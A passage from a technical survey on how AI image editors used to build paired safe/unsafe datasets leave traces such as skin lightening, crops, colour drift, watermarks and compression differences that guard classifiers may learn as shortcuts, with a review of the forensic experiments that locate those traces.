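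The scoring rule probably inflates the overall rate. When the two models' scores differed by one point, the team averaged them and rounded halves up, so a 3 and a 4 counted as lighter skin, while a 2 and a 3 counted as no change. The same rule applied to every group, so it is less likely to explain the differences between groups.

Human raters also reported only about a third as much lightening as the models' scores indicated. Thirty paid raters scored a sample of 500 edited portraits, with three raters for each. Their average scores for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22, where 3 is neutral, while the models' averages for the same images were between 3.46 and 3.64. The raters' scores still differed significantly between racial groups, which supports the main finding, but 62% to 71% is best treated as a high estimate.

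The audit's instructions also called for larger changes than a typical safety edit. An executive's portrait may need a suit, an office and flattering light, and brighter light makes skin look lighter even if the editor doesn't change the face. Replacing a knife with a newspaper requires none of this, so lightening may be rarer in safety pairs. The audit didn't include an instruction to leave the portrait unchanged, so it didn't measure how much the editors lighten skin when no new role or setting is requested.

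In a smaller test in the same paper, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit matched the gender stereotype of an occupation in 84% and 86% of cases. This is weaker evidence of an off-target change, because most of the instructions contained "he" or "she" and the models may have been following that wording.

### How far written constraints help

Seo and colleagues also tested whether a more explicit instruction prevents these changes. They used a vision-language model to describe each person's visible features, then put the description before the original instruction. One description included an instruction to keep the person's "deep brown skin with warm undertones", face shape and braided hair.

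With FLUX.2-dev, the constraints lowered the skin-tone score by an average of 0.46 points across the seven groups, including 0.72 for Black people, 0.68 for Indian people and 0.03 for White people. The editor's original score was 3.70, which is 0.70 above neutral, so the constraints removed roughly two thirds of the lightening. They also lowered the success of the edits by an average of 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Someone building safety pairs this way would have to reject more edits that failed to remove the weapon.

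The paper reports even larger reductions in the score for apparent change of race, up to 1.48 points for Black people, but these conflict with its other figures. FLUX.2-dev started at an average of 1.62 on a scale whose lowest value is 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62. Yet the published reductions average 0.87 across the seven groups, and the groups are about equal in size. The constraints may well have helped, but by how much is uncertain.

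### What a guard model could learn from lighter skin

Suppose a dataset starts with 1,000 unsafe photographs of one person each, 500 with light skin and 500 with dark skin. An editing model makes a safe version of every photograph, and in 50 of the safe versions a dark-skinned person looks light-skinned. Of the 1,050 images that show light skin, 550 are safe, or 52.4%. Of the 950 that show dark skin, 450 are safe, or 47.4%. The edits have made skin tone a weak predictor of the label, and a classifier that learns this will flag images of dark-skinned people as unsafe slightly more often, whatever the people are doing.

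Changes in skin tone can also leak the label, especially within a pair, even when they are too small to move anyone from one group to the other. Suppose edits lighten the skin in 73% of the pairs showing Black people and leave it unchanged in the rest. A rule that labels the lighter image safe, and picks at random when there is no difference, would be right in 86.5% of these pairs. At the 44% rate for White people, it would be right in 72%.

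The claim that a guard model would learn this bias is an inference. Seo and colleagues measured edited portraits but didn't train a classifier on them, and no published experiment seems to have tested this with safety pairs. A classifier might ignore skin tone because another trace, such as the texture left by the decoder, separates the images more reliably.

The possibility still deserves attention because skin tone varies among ordinary uploads. A classifier that relies on it would make more false alarms for some people than for others, and its overall accuracy could still look normal. Reliance on decoder texture is easier to notice, since ordinary uploads haven't been through an editor and the classifier treats nearly all of them alike.

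Skin lightening can also distort a test of a guard model that has never trained on the pairs. If the model already associates dark skin with danger, the lighter skin in the safe image lowers the danger score it assigns, and the drop looks like a response to the weapon's removal. If all the edits instead made safe images unsafe, the effect would reverse, and lighter skin would become evidence of danger.

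### Shifts in framing, position and colour

Some editors change the framing even when told to copy an image exactly. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) told Google's Nano Banana Pro to replicate images without alterations. The editor almost always cropped the image in the first step, possibly because it can only produce certain side lengths. For example, an image of 5632 by 3072 pixels came back as 2816 by 1504 at the default resolution. Half the original height is 1536 pixels, so the editor had removed about 2% of the height.

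Few people would notice this crop, but it is easy to detect. If a classifier shrinks both images to the same square, everything in the edited one becomes about 2% taller than in the original. Straight edges and repeating patterns, such as windows or floor tiles, then fall on different pixels. The amount of cropping depends on the source image's shape, so it may vary across a collection of photographs with many shapes but would be the same for every photograph from one camera.

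Zhao and Brown (2026), in *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement*, describe similar faults in photographs that Nano Banana had retouched. Improving the tone or brightening a dark scene should leave every outline in place, but the editor sometimes shifted or warped the scene, changed the field of view, distorted faces and lettering, or added clouds and extra people. It also returned images with fewer pixels than the camera had recorded.

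The lower resolution removes fine detail, while retouching often makes the remaining edges crisper. Zhao and Brown considered crisper edges common enough to imitate with a sharpening filter when they made artificial training data. An edited image can therefore have strong outlines but little fine texture, and a classifier could learn that combination even if the average sharpness stays the same.

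Zhao and Brown's test doesn't measure how often these changes happen. For retouched tone, they selected 285 scenes by hand because the scenes had visible faults. The outlines of the source and retouched versions of these scenes had a similarity of only 0.50, where 1 means identical. A random sample would presumably score higher.

*PaintBench* measures unnecessary changes more exactly, although only for drawings of simple shapes. Xu and colleagues tested 11 editors on 1,920 tasks and counted the pixels whose colour changed by more than a small tolerance. When the task required changing at least 256 by 256 pixels, the editors typically changed one to eight times the necessary area. When the required region was smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, they changed about 50 to 1,400 times the necessary area. For a region of 700 pixels in a 1024 by 1024 image, a factor of 1,400 means that 93% of the image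 changed.

This result is relevant to safety pairs because they often depend on a small object, such as a cigarette or a distant gun. But colour shifts are easy to count on flat backgrounds, and the ratios may differ for photographs.

Editing systems rarely reproduce colours exactly. Nano Banana 2 reproduced 13.6% of the pixels that should have stayed the same when the colours were common, but only 0.9% when they were unusual. Qwen-Image-Edit did best on unusual colours, at 3.6%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the training images contained far more of the common colours. If editors also shift unusual colours towards common ones, the shift has a consistent direction and can leak the label. The published accuracies don't show whether this happens, because they count errors without recording the direction in which each colour shifted.

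### Drift over repeated edits

Repeating an edit makes small recurring changes visible. If an editor adds half a brightness step each time, nobody will see it after one edit, but ten edits add five steps. Tang and colleagues ran most of their tests for 100 rounds, using each output as the next input, and produced 28,000 images. After about 5 to 10 rounds, the images from Nano Banana Pro had obvious noise, a green tint and distorted texture. Explicitly telling the model to remove noise didn't help.

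Three other editors also degraded the images, each in a different way. Nano Banana 2 Fast produced wrinkles that followed the outlines of objects, and FLUX.2-dev added scattered small dots. Qwen-Image-Edit simplified textures and copied objects from the right side of the picture to the left. A classifier that learned one editor's pattern might therefore miss images from another. The source images were all AI-generated, and Tang and colleagues caution that results may differ for photographs.

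Standard quality filters don't reliably catch this damage. Tang and colleagues tested 23 measures that rate an image without comparing it to a reference, and only two consistently rated the degraded images as worse. On BRISQUE, a widely used measure where lower is better, one clean image scored 34.1 and its twentieth copy, which was full of noise, scored −9.8. A dataset builder who kept the edits with the best BRISQUE scores could unintentionally select those with the strongest trace.

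The type of edit also affects how much error accumulates. *ACEdit* found that existing editors can maintain quality over long sequences when each edit replaces both the subject and the background, because there is little old content to preserve. Errors accumulate most when the same content has to persist, as in safety pairs, where nearly everything except the unsafe feature should stay the same. Tang and colleagues observed a related effect when an editor repeatedly added fruit to a picture of a table. The new fruit sometimes looked clean while the older background grew noisier, so the two no longer matched in quality.

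*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) attributes this decline to training on examples that start from clean images, which doesn't prepare an editor for the flawed output of its own that it receives from the second round onwards. The paper found the same pattern in different models that were repeatedly told to change nothing. *MTEdit* (2026) reports that most editors, including closed commercial ones, showed increasing visual drift over eight rounds, with artefacts in the sky by the last round.

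Part of the drift appears to be systematic. Wang and colleagues, who traced most of the drift in colour and tone to the transformer, adjusted the mean and standard deviation of the coarse part of the image's code after each round to match the average of earlier rounds. On photographs, this raised FLUX.2's structural similarity after ten empty edits from 0.70–0.81 to 0.79–0.93, and Qwen Image 2.0's from 0.43–0.46 to 0.62–0.71. Two numbers for each channel of the code therefore account for much of the drift, as they would if the editor were steadily shifting the tone of the whole picture. A label leak requires this shift to have the same direction in different photographs, and whether it does remains an open question.

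Ye and colleagues found that over repeated edits, regions that should have stayed the same gradually took on the texture and style that the generator tends to produce, even when each single edit looked realistic. Several editors' pixel scores for these regions improved from round to round while the images moved further from the original. The proposed explanation is that an image already close to the generator's usual style changes less when it is edited again. If this is right, photographs that started out very different become more alike with each edit, which makes them easier to separate from unedited ones.

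Safety pairs usually involve a single edit, so drift matters mainly where the number of edits varies. The number can differ between the labels, as in Banerjee and colleagues' pairs, or within one label, if a dataset builder fixes some faulty edits with further edits.

### Watermarks in the pixels and records in the file

Some providers deliberately make their images recognisable. Google DeepMind's SynthID is a watermark made of tiny changes to the pixels. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that SynthID marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery. Google adds the watermark after the image is generated, so the same system works for any model.

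The method uses two neural networks that learn together. An encoder f adds the mark to an image x, and a decoder g tries to tell whether an image has it. Training minimises

E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

The loss ℓ is high when the decoder gives the wrong answer. The first term covers marked images and the second covers unmarked ones. The transformation τ stands for everyday processing, such as resizing, cropping or compression, so the decoder has to recognise the mark afterwards. The condition on the right limits the visible difference d between the original and the marked image to a small amount ε. Google staff compared marked and unmarked images side by side, and the team wanted them to pick out the marked one only about half the time.

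OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (19 May 2026) announced the same watermark, SynthID, for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* names Kakao and ElevenLabs as further adopters.

Both companies also use C2PA Content Credentials, a standard for recording where a file came from. The record is metadata stored in the file alongside the image. It lists the tool that created or edited the picture and includes a cryptographic signature that shows who issued the record. OpenAI began adding these records in 2024, and Google uses them in "a growing number" of its generative tools.

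C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks create different risks for a paired dataset. A guard model normally receives only the pixels, so it can't learn from the metadata unless another part of the system passes it on. OpenAI warns that uploading or resizing an image, changing its format, or taking a screenshot can remove the metadata. SynthID is in the pixels, and its developers designed it to survive this processing. Converting every image in a dataset to the same format may therefore delete the record of which images came from an editor but leave a watermark that a classifier can detect.

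Only some editors add a watermark to their images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) notes that some commercial generators don't, and that open-weight generators running on a person's own computer add none. Helbling and colleagues ran FLUX.1 Kontext on their own hardware, so their safe images probably carry no provider's watermark. Piao and colleagues used Google's Nano Banana, so their safe images very probably carry Google's SynthID watermark, while the untouched unsafe photographs don't. If their guard model benefited from recognising edits, it may have recognised them partly by the watermark, although nobody has tested this.

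The date of an edit can also affect whether it carries a watermark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X. Only 36 (18%) carried the SynthID watermark, and the earliest of these dated from 25 April 2026, more than three weeks before the official announcement. Someone who used this model throughout that spring could have unknowingly mixed marked and unmarked edits in one dataset.

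Images from Gemini's website also have a visible logo, which is an even simpler cue. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested whether Gemini could identify its own portraits as AI-generated with the logo cropped out, SynthID neutralised, or both. Gemini identified all of them in every condition. The paper attributes this to other flaws in the images, so removing the marks would not make an edited image look untouched. The result doesn't show how often Gemini would wrongly flag a photograph. The test also measured a large model's judgement of faces, whereas a guard model would learn its cue from labelled pairs.

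### Learning a watermark without the key

Providers keep their watermark decoders secret or restrict access to them, but a classifier may be able to detect a watermark without one. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) trained ResNet18, a small image classifier, on 7,500 images labeled as watermarked and 7,500 labeled as unwatermarked. They didn't give it the key or any description of the watermarking method. All the images came from the same generator, so the classifier couldn't succeed by distinguishing photographs from synthetic images.

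The network learned to recognise every earlier watermark in the comparison and made no errors on images it had not trained on. These watermarks included older ones that alter an image's frequencies, others that use neural networks to hide a message, and some that change the generation process itself. The network failed only on the paper's own watermark, where it memorised the training images but was right 50% of the time on new ones, the same as guessing.

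One watermark works by choosing the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. A secret code determines whether each number in the noise is positive or negative, and these signs look random to anyone without the key. As a group, the generated images are practically indistinguishable from unmarked ones. A watermark therefore doesn't have to leak the label, but this method requires the provider to build the mark into the generator.

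SynthID was not in this comparison. There seems to be no published test in which a classifier learned to recognise it without the key, but there are reasons to expect that one could. Gowal and colleagues state that a watermark of this kind must shift the distribution of images in a detectable way, because the decoder receives only the marked image. Gunn and colleagues argue that a mark added after generation can't be undetectable without further assumptions, since anyone with the original image can tell that the marked one differs.

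Neither argument shows that a guard model would learn SynthID from a few thousand pairs. People who use an editor through a company's website never receive the unmarked version of their edit. Gowal and colleagues note that providers may want watermarks to vary with the hidden message, or to be difficult for a substitute network to learn, so that outsiders can't copy the watermarking model. This could make SynthID harder to learn than the marks that Gunn and colleagues tested. Gunn and colleagues also trained on 15,000 images, about five times as many as in the whole dataset of Helbling and colleagues.

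Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding needles in a haystack*, found watermarks with even less information. They started with a suspect collection, in which a few unidentified images had a watermark, and a clean collection of similar images. They trained a network to score the clean collection low and the suspect one high. Unmarked images appear in both collections, so their effects on training largely cancel out, and the marked images end up with the highest scores. The AUROC was above 0.9 for most collections with a single type of watermark and above 0.7 for those with several.

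The network had no labels for individual images, and Pan and colleagues assumed that only about 5% of the suspect images had a watermark. The watermark is much easier to learn from a safety dataset in which a watermarking editor made all the safe images by editing unsafe ones. Every safe image then has the watermark and no unsafe image does, so the safety labels also work as watermark labels for the classifier.

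### Image size and compression

Editors also leave cues in the size and format of their output. Many source photographs come from the web as JPEG files. JPEG compression stores fine detail only roughly within each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves faint block edges and gaps in the range of frequencies. Editors often return the edited image in a lossless format, or compress it once more at the provider's own setting.

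Researchers who build detectors for AI-generated images ran into this problem first. Several of their datasets stored real images as JPEGs and generated ones in a lossless format. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors trained on GenImage, a large dataset of this type, had learned to use compression and image size. Removing both differences made the detectors much more robust to JPEG compression and considerably changed their accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators. Some earlier comparisons between detectors had therefore partly measured how well each one recognised a file format.

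Later work tried to rule out these cues. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) used a version of GenImage with 5,000 real images and 5,000 generated ones compressed at a quality close to that of the real ones. It also tested detectors on a collection of uncompressed real and generated images, so a good score couldn't come from JPEG traces. To reduce differences in content, it included datasets whose generated images were made from automatic descriptions of the real ones. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reported results separately for compressed and uncompressed photographs, and some established detectors behaved inconsistently between the two.

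These datasets contained mostly unrelated real and generated images, whereas the two images in a safety pair have nearly the same content. This makes format cues more dangerous, because there are fewer other differences between the images. A photograph of a man with a knife and its edited version may differ in a few thousand pixels around the hand, but their compression histories differ across the whole picture. Saving both files in the same format makes them look alike, but it can't restore the block edges that the editor smoothed away or remove those that remain in the source.

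Image size can affect a guard model's input in two ways. Some vision-language models process images at close to their original size and divide larger ones into more patches, so the number of patches reveals the size directly. Others shrink every image to fixed dimensions, which hides the original size but can still leave traces of it. Reducing an image from 5,632 pixels to 336 blends far more pixels together than reducing one from 1,408, so the results can differ in sharpness and in the jaggedness of thin lines, depending on the resizing method.

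Image size alone revealed most of the labels in part of MSSBench. In a paired dataset edited in one direction, size could be an even stronger cue if the editor returns only a few standard sizes and the source photographs have different ones.

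## Experiments that locate the traces of an edit

Researchers locate the traces of an edit by swapping regions between an edited image and its source and checking how a classifier's output changes. The classifiers in these experiments detect AI editing, not unsafe content, but when all pairs are edited in the same direction, such as from safe to unsafe, detecting the edit is enough to predict the safety label.

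### Swapping the background and the edited region

Nebioglu and colleagues, who also derived an explanation for why an autoencoder round trip removes fine noise, built 30,000 image triplets. Each contains a real photograph, an ordinary inpainted version, and a copy of the inpainted version with the original pixels restored outside the region marked for inpainting. The photographs show faces, streets, rooms and everyday scenes. The marked region covers a median of about 4% of the image, so most of the edits are small, as in many safety pairs. The team saved all three versions as JPEGs in the same way to rule out differences in file format.

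They also built mixed images to test the region and the background separately. The table shows how often Corvi2023, a detector that relies on frequency patterns, flagged each kind as AI-generated.

| Image | Marked region | Background | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | original | original | 1% |
| Round trip only | re-decoded | re-decoded | 91% |
| Original region pasted into an inpainted image | original | re-decoded | 88% |
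| Ordinary inpainting | generated | re-decoded | 89% |
| Inpainting with the background restored | generated | original | 11% |

Replacing the generated region with the original one barely changed the share of images the detector flagged, from 89% to 88%. Restoring the original background reduced the share to 11%. The detector also flagged 91% of photographs that had gone through the autoencoder with no edit. It was therefore responding almost entirely to the re-decoded background, although adding the generated region to an original background raised the share from 1% to 11%.

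Pasting can leave a border between two kinds of pixels, but that border doesn't explain why Corvi2023 flagged so few restored images. The detector also flagged only 10% of images from RePaint, an older inpainting model that has no autoencoder and keeps the background without any pasting afterwards.

Among the other detectors, DDA, which was trained on reconstructed photographs, flagged 94% of the round trips. C2P-CLIP, which uses features from the image encoder CLIP, flagged 68%, and SPAI, which analyses frequencies, flagged 61%. Their published accuracy and recall imply that C2P-CLIP also flags about 27% of untouched photographs and SPAI about 42%, so the round trip alone added about 41 percentage points for C2P-CLIP and 19 for SPAI. The background mattered about twice as much as the generated content for SPAI, and dozens of times as much for Corvi2023. A re-decoded background is therefore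 an easy cue, but classifiers differ in how much they use it.

To find out what kind of cue the background contains, Nebioglu and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to statistics of the background alone. The classifier that used the power at each spatial frequency separated real from inpainted images with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.658 for texture statistics and 0.612 for colour statistics. After restoration, the two backgrounds contain the same pixels, so every classifier scored exactly 0.500.

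The team also measured how far each stage of inpainting moves the background's frequency spectrum away from the original. The round trip through the autoencoder alone produced 97.3% of the total shift. Running the diffusion model while keeping the background's code fixed added another 1.6%. These figures apply to inpainting, which leaves the code outside the marked region almost unchanged. The autoencoder's share is probably smaller for instruction-based editors, because they rebuild the code for the whole image.

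Better autoencoders leave a weaker but still easily detected trace in the background. Corvi2023 was 95.1% accurate on inpainting by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 88.2% accurate on inpainting by FLUX.1 Fill, whose autoencoder alters the background less. The detector predates FLUX.1, which may explain part of the difference. The safe images of Helbling and colleagues went through the same autoencoder, so they probably carry a similar trace.

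### What restoring the background leaves behind

A detector may ignore the generated region only because the background is an easier cue. Nebioglu and colleagues therefore trained four standard image classifiers on the triplets, some with ordinary inpainting and some with restored backgrounds. The table gives their accuracy, with AUROC in brackets.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on ordinary inpainting | Trained on ordinary, tested on restored | Trained and tested on restored |
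|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 98.4% (0.998) | 59.8% (0.825) | 75.3% (0.890) |
| ResNet-50 | 97.3% (0.996) | 55.7% (0.682) | 71.2% (0.838) |
| EfficientNet | 95.2% (0.991) | 56.7% (0.749) | 67.2% (0.771) |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.9% (0.908) | 60.3% (0.689) | 63.0% (0.709) |

A classifier learned to detect ordinary inpainting with 92.1% accuracy from only a tenth of the data, which is at most 3,000 photographs and their inpainted versions. Helbling and colleagues' dataset has about half as many pairs, so a classifier might learn the trace from a dataset of that size too.

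Restored images were harder to detect, but the best classifier still identified them with 75.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.890. These images differ from the photographs only in the edited region and its border. If a safety dataset restored every background but still edited only the unsafe images, a classifier that detects edits this well would predict the safety labels equally well. The same concern applies to the 60 partly restored pairs of Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues.

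The AUROC values also show that the classifiers trained on ordinary inpainting had learned more than the background. The CLIP model's accuracy fell to 59.8% on restored images, but it still ranked them above real photographs with an AUROC of 0.825. Most of its errors came from a cut-off suited to the stronger trace.

An EfficientNet trained only on crops of the marked region classified 88.7% of test crops correctly, so the region alone can reveal the edit. Nebioglu and colleagues did not separate the possible reasons, which include the decoder's texture, implausible objects and typical choices of content. The reason matters for safety pairs because a sham edit could give both images the same decoder texture but would not make the inserted object look more natural.

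Restored images were easier to detect when the edited region was larger. B-Free, a detector designed to avoid dataset biases, flagged 99% of them when the region covered more than 40% of the picture and 51% when it covered at most 5%. Even the lower figure is well above chance, although the team describes it as chance level. A detector that guessed would flag real photographs and edits equally often, and B-Free flagged only about 2% of real photographs.

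Restoring the background can also make an edit easier to locate. For *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) inpainted about 3,100 photographs with several models, including three versions of FLUX.1. For most models, they saved both the fully redrawn image and a version with only the edited region pasted into the original. They then tested tools that mark the edited pixels. CAT-Net, the best tool on pasted images, had an average F1 score of 0.89 on them and 0.02 on fully redrawn ones. TruFor scored 0.75 and 0.14.

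Tools that locate edits, such as CAT-Net, look for a mismatch between one part of an image and the rest. A fully redrawn image has no such mismatch, because all its pixels come from the same decoder. CAT-Net did just as well when the edited regions were random rectangles and the editing model received no description of what to draw, so it wasn't just picking out prominent objects. Further training on fully redrawn images raised one tool's score on them from 0.13 to 0.74, but tools trained on images from a single generator did badly on images from others.

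### Editors that redraw the whole picture

Restoring the background requires a mask that marks where the edit belongs, but Lee and colleagues point out that many commercial editors take text instructions without a mask. Nebioglu and colleagues couldn't run their exact test on these editors, and they call this the main gap in their evidence.

Bazyleva, Bonettini and Bharaj (2025), in *X-Edit*, offer some indirect evidence about edit traces. They gave 167,026 web photographs to InstructPix2Pix, an early editor that follows written instructions and takes no mask. An EfficientNet then distinguished edited images from originals with 99.93% accuracy. Maps of the pixels that influenced its decisions showed them spread across the picture, even when the edit only added hats. The classifier therefore seems to have used something other than the requested change, which could be the decoder's trace or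 a difference in size or compression between the web photographs and the editor's output.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues ran a more careful test in *Seeing the Edit* (November 2026). They used edits by Google's Nano Banana, the editor Piao and colleagues used to make their safety pairs. To remove obvious differences, the team matched the sizes of the photographs to those of the edits, resampled every image and gave all of them the same final JPEG compression. Simple classifiers given only file properties such as size then scored AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54.

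The team trained three forensic detectors on 10,000 edits, each paired with its untouched source photograph, as in a safety dataset edited in one direction. On new photographs, the detectors reached AUROCs between 0.987 and 1.000. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reached 0.931 after training on 13,923 edits and the same number of photographs.

To locate the trace without a mask from the editor, Nguyen and colleagues aligned each edit with its source and marked every pixel that had visibly changed. For 630 edits, they swapped the marked region between the two images. They also pasted a recompressed copy of the source's own region back into the source to check whether pasting alone would trigger the detectors. They processed all versions identically. The table shows how well each model separated these versions from the source photographs.

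| Version compared with the source photograph | TruFor (AUROC) | MVSS-Net (AUROC) | Vision-language model (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete edit | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.880 |
| Editor's output with the edit undone | 0.824 | 0.985 | 0.699 |
| Edited region on the original photograph | 0.719 | 0.921 | 0.638 |
| Source with its own recompressed region | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.532 |

All three models recognised an image with the edit undone more easily than one that contained only the edit. This doesn't mean each background pixel carries a stronger trace, because the background usually covers more of the picture than the edit. MVSS-Net, a forensic detector, recognised Nano Banana's background almost perfectly. In a set of safety pairs made this way, it could predict nearly every label without seeing the object that made the image unsafe.

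The edited regions were also recognisable on their own, at AUROCs from 0.638 to 0.921. This agrees with the inpainting result, in which a trace remained in the edited region after the background was restored. The classifiers had never trained on images with restored backgrounds, so one that had might do better.

The vision-language model's other answers also suggest a trace that covers the whole picture. The model detected 58.5% of edits with no visible evidence and 60.3% of the others. When it called an image edited, it marked the entire image as changed in 65% of cases. Its AUROC for recognising undone edits only fell from 0.699 to 0.691 after training on 3,000 additional pairs in which such edits counted as authentic.

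The classifier needed many examples to learn the trace. With a quarter of the training data, about 3,500 edits, its AUROC fell from 0.931 to about 0.72. A vision-language model fine-tuned on 1,500 safety pairs might learn much less about the editor than one trained on ten times as many. But a small dataset doesn't prevent every type of classifier from learning the trace, since Nebioglu and colleagues needed far fewer examples to train an EfficientNet.

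The trace was also specific to the editor. Nguyen and colleagues ran 390 of the same photographs and instructions through Qwen-Image-Edit. TruFor's score fell from 0.941 on the Nano Banana versions to 0.412 on these, and MVSS-Net's fell from 1.000 to 0.690. None of the best trained models exceeded 0.596 overall on edits by 18 further systems. However, MVSS-Net scored 0.846 on edits by Nano Banana Pro, a later Google editor. A classifier that learns one editor's trace can therefore score very well on pairs from that editor but lose most of the advantage on pairs from another.

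The experiment can't show whether this trace comes from redrawing the image or from SynthID, the invisible watermark in Google's images. Either could cover the whole picture and explain the partial transfer to Nano Banana Pro. Repeating the test with detectors trained on an editor that adds no watermark would help separate the two causes. Nobody seems to have run such a test for FLUX.1 Kontext running on a user's own hardware, so the strength of the trace in Helbling and colleagues' pairs remains unmeasured.

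### What frozen image encoders pick up

Training changed many of the internal weights of the models in these tests. A linear probe leaves the encoder frozen, so it can use an edit trace only if the encoder already represents it. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to seven encoders to distinguish real photographs from images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from scratch. The probe on DINOv3, a recent encoder from Meta, averaged 96.4% accuracy on images from eight generators and 94.0% on four collections from social media and other online sources.

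The probes missed most autoencoder round trips. Those on the four newest encoders flagged between 0.4% and 17% of photographs that had gone through three different autoencoders. DDA, which was trained on reconstructed photographs, flagged 68% to 99.7% of the same images. Fully generated images have unusual content and composition as well as decoder traces, and the probes seem to have relied mostly on properties that a round trip doesn't change.

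On photographs with local edits, the same four probes scored between 45% and 62%. Zhou and colleagues call this poor performance and suggest that the unaltered parts of the picture outweigh the edited region when the encoder averages its features. But the scores are probably the share of edited images that the probes flagged, because an older detector scored only 7% to 12%, which would be far below chance if the scores also covered real photographs. In other tests, the DINOv3 probe wrongly flagged only 5% to 7% of real photographs. If its error rate on real photographs was similar here, flagging about half of the local edits would be well above chance.

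The encoder's training data also seems to matter. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of DINOv3 with the same architecture, one trained on web images and one on satellite photographs. In a collection of realistic AI images, the probe on the web version recognised 89.5% as generated, while the probe on the satellite version recognised 12.1%. The team attributes this gap to the web version having already seen many AI-generated pictures. But satellite photographs also differ from everyday scenes in almost every other respect, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

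Older encoders did much worse on the online collections, averaging 61.0% for SigLIP and 63.6% for DINOv2. Helbling and colleagues used encoders from these two families when they found that edited images improved their safety probes. The improvement may not carry over to newer encoders, which may represent AI-generated content more clearly and so make it easier for a probe to treat edited images as safe.

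A probe's failure to detect a round trip also does not prove that the encoder has discarded the trace. Zhou and colleagues never trained their probes on round trips or edits, so the probes were not trained to use these differences. Training on safety pairs would encourage a probe to use the trace, because it would predict the label. Nguyen and colleagues froze their model's vision encoder and trained only the language model and the layers that connect the two. The model still separated Nano Banana edits from photographs at an AUROC of 0.880 under identical processing, so the frozen encoder's features must have contained enough information to recognise many of the edits. However, a linear probe is far smaller than the part they trained and may not be able to extract the same information.

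Whether an edit trace becomes a shortcut therefore depends on both the encoder and the training data. Even if a probe trained on fully generated images ignores round trips, it could learn to use them when trained on a dataset in which only one class has been through an editor.

### Whether vision-language models and people recognise edits

Many guard models are vision-language models, which can also answer direct questions about whether an image was edited. Without special training, they do little better than guessing. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four balanced sets of edited and authentic images, and it was right 54.3% of the time. On Nano Banana edits, Nguyen and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56 for four models without such training, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

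These results are mildly reassuring for tests in which a guard model has never trained on the pairs. They don't rule out an effect on its safety judgements, because a model may respond to an edited look without being able to identify it. Comparing the model's danger scores before and after a sham edit would measure this effect more directly.

Udayanga and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for identifying edited images and marking the changed region. Its average detection accuracy rose to 80.8%, with 95.1% on MagicBrush, a dataset of edits by OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and 59.0% on manipulated faces. Although the model usually detected the edits in MagicBrush, it located them poorly. The average overlap between the marked region and the real edit was only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

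A visible watermark may explain part of this. Nguyen and colleagues note that every DALL-E 2 edit in MagicBrush has one in its bottom-right corner, which they cropped out before their own tests. Udayanga and colleagues resized the images to 500 by 500 pixels, which would leave the watermark in place. Their model could have learned to detect the watermark, so 95.1% may overstate its ability to recognise the edits themselves.

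The format of the answer can also determine whether a model uses a trace. When Nguyen and colleagues trained their model to give its verdict first and then mark the region, it reached an AUROC of 0.931. When they trained it on the same images to describe the evidence first, it reached only 0.531. The description had largely fixed the verdict before the model gave it, and most descriptions of edited images did not identify an edited region. Putting the verdict first and giving it more weight in training raised the score to 0.872. A guard model that must explain its reasoning before it judges safety might also make less use of an invisible trace, but nobody has tested this on safety pairs.

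People recognise edits better than untrained models do, but far less reliably than trained classifiers. Nebioglu and colleagues showed 20 images, one at a time, to each of 153 participants from ten countries and asked whether each image was real or AI-edited. Participants correctly classified 71.6% of real photographs, 63.8% of ordinary inpainted images and 56.2% of inpainted images with restored backgrounds.

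Participants called 56.2% of restored images edited, about twice the 28.4% rate for real photographs. The paper describes 56.2% as close to guessing, but this figure covers only edited images. Under the usual assumption that judgements are normally distributed, participants' answers correspond to an AUROC of about 0.74 for ordinary inpainting and 0.70 for restored images. The best trained classifier reached 0.998 and 0.890, respectively.

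Faces account for much of the difference between the two kinds of edit. When the edited region was away from the face, participants recognised 70.6% of ordinary inpainted portraits but only 55.1% of those with restored backgrounds. For rooms without people, the figures were 57.9% and 57.3%. The autoencoder had slightly altered the faces, and participants apparently noticed. Safety pairs often show people, so reviewers may notice similar damage, although newer autoencoders probably cause less of it.

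Visible traces of an edit can remain even after careful human checking. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), a test of whether models notice that an object lacks an essential part, three annotators rated 452 originals and 452 edited images without knowing which were which. The benchmark's makers had already redone edits that at least two annotators considered badly flawed. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher means more visible artefacts, the edited images still averaged 2.8 and the originals 1.4. Some annotators may have counted the missing part as an artefact, so the gap may not be due only to the editor's flaws.

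## Experiments on what classifiers and probes learn from edited data

Developers train forensic detectors to find edit traces. A safety classifier learns from safety labels, so it might ignore a trace that it could detect. To find out, researchers train classifiers on data in which editing or generation predicts the label, then test them on images where it doesn't. Most of these experiments concern animals, faces, industrial defects or medical scans, and many use images generated from scratch rather than edited ones.

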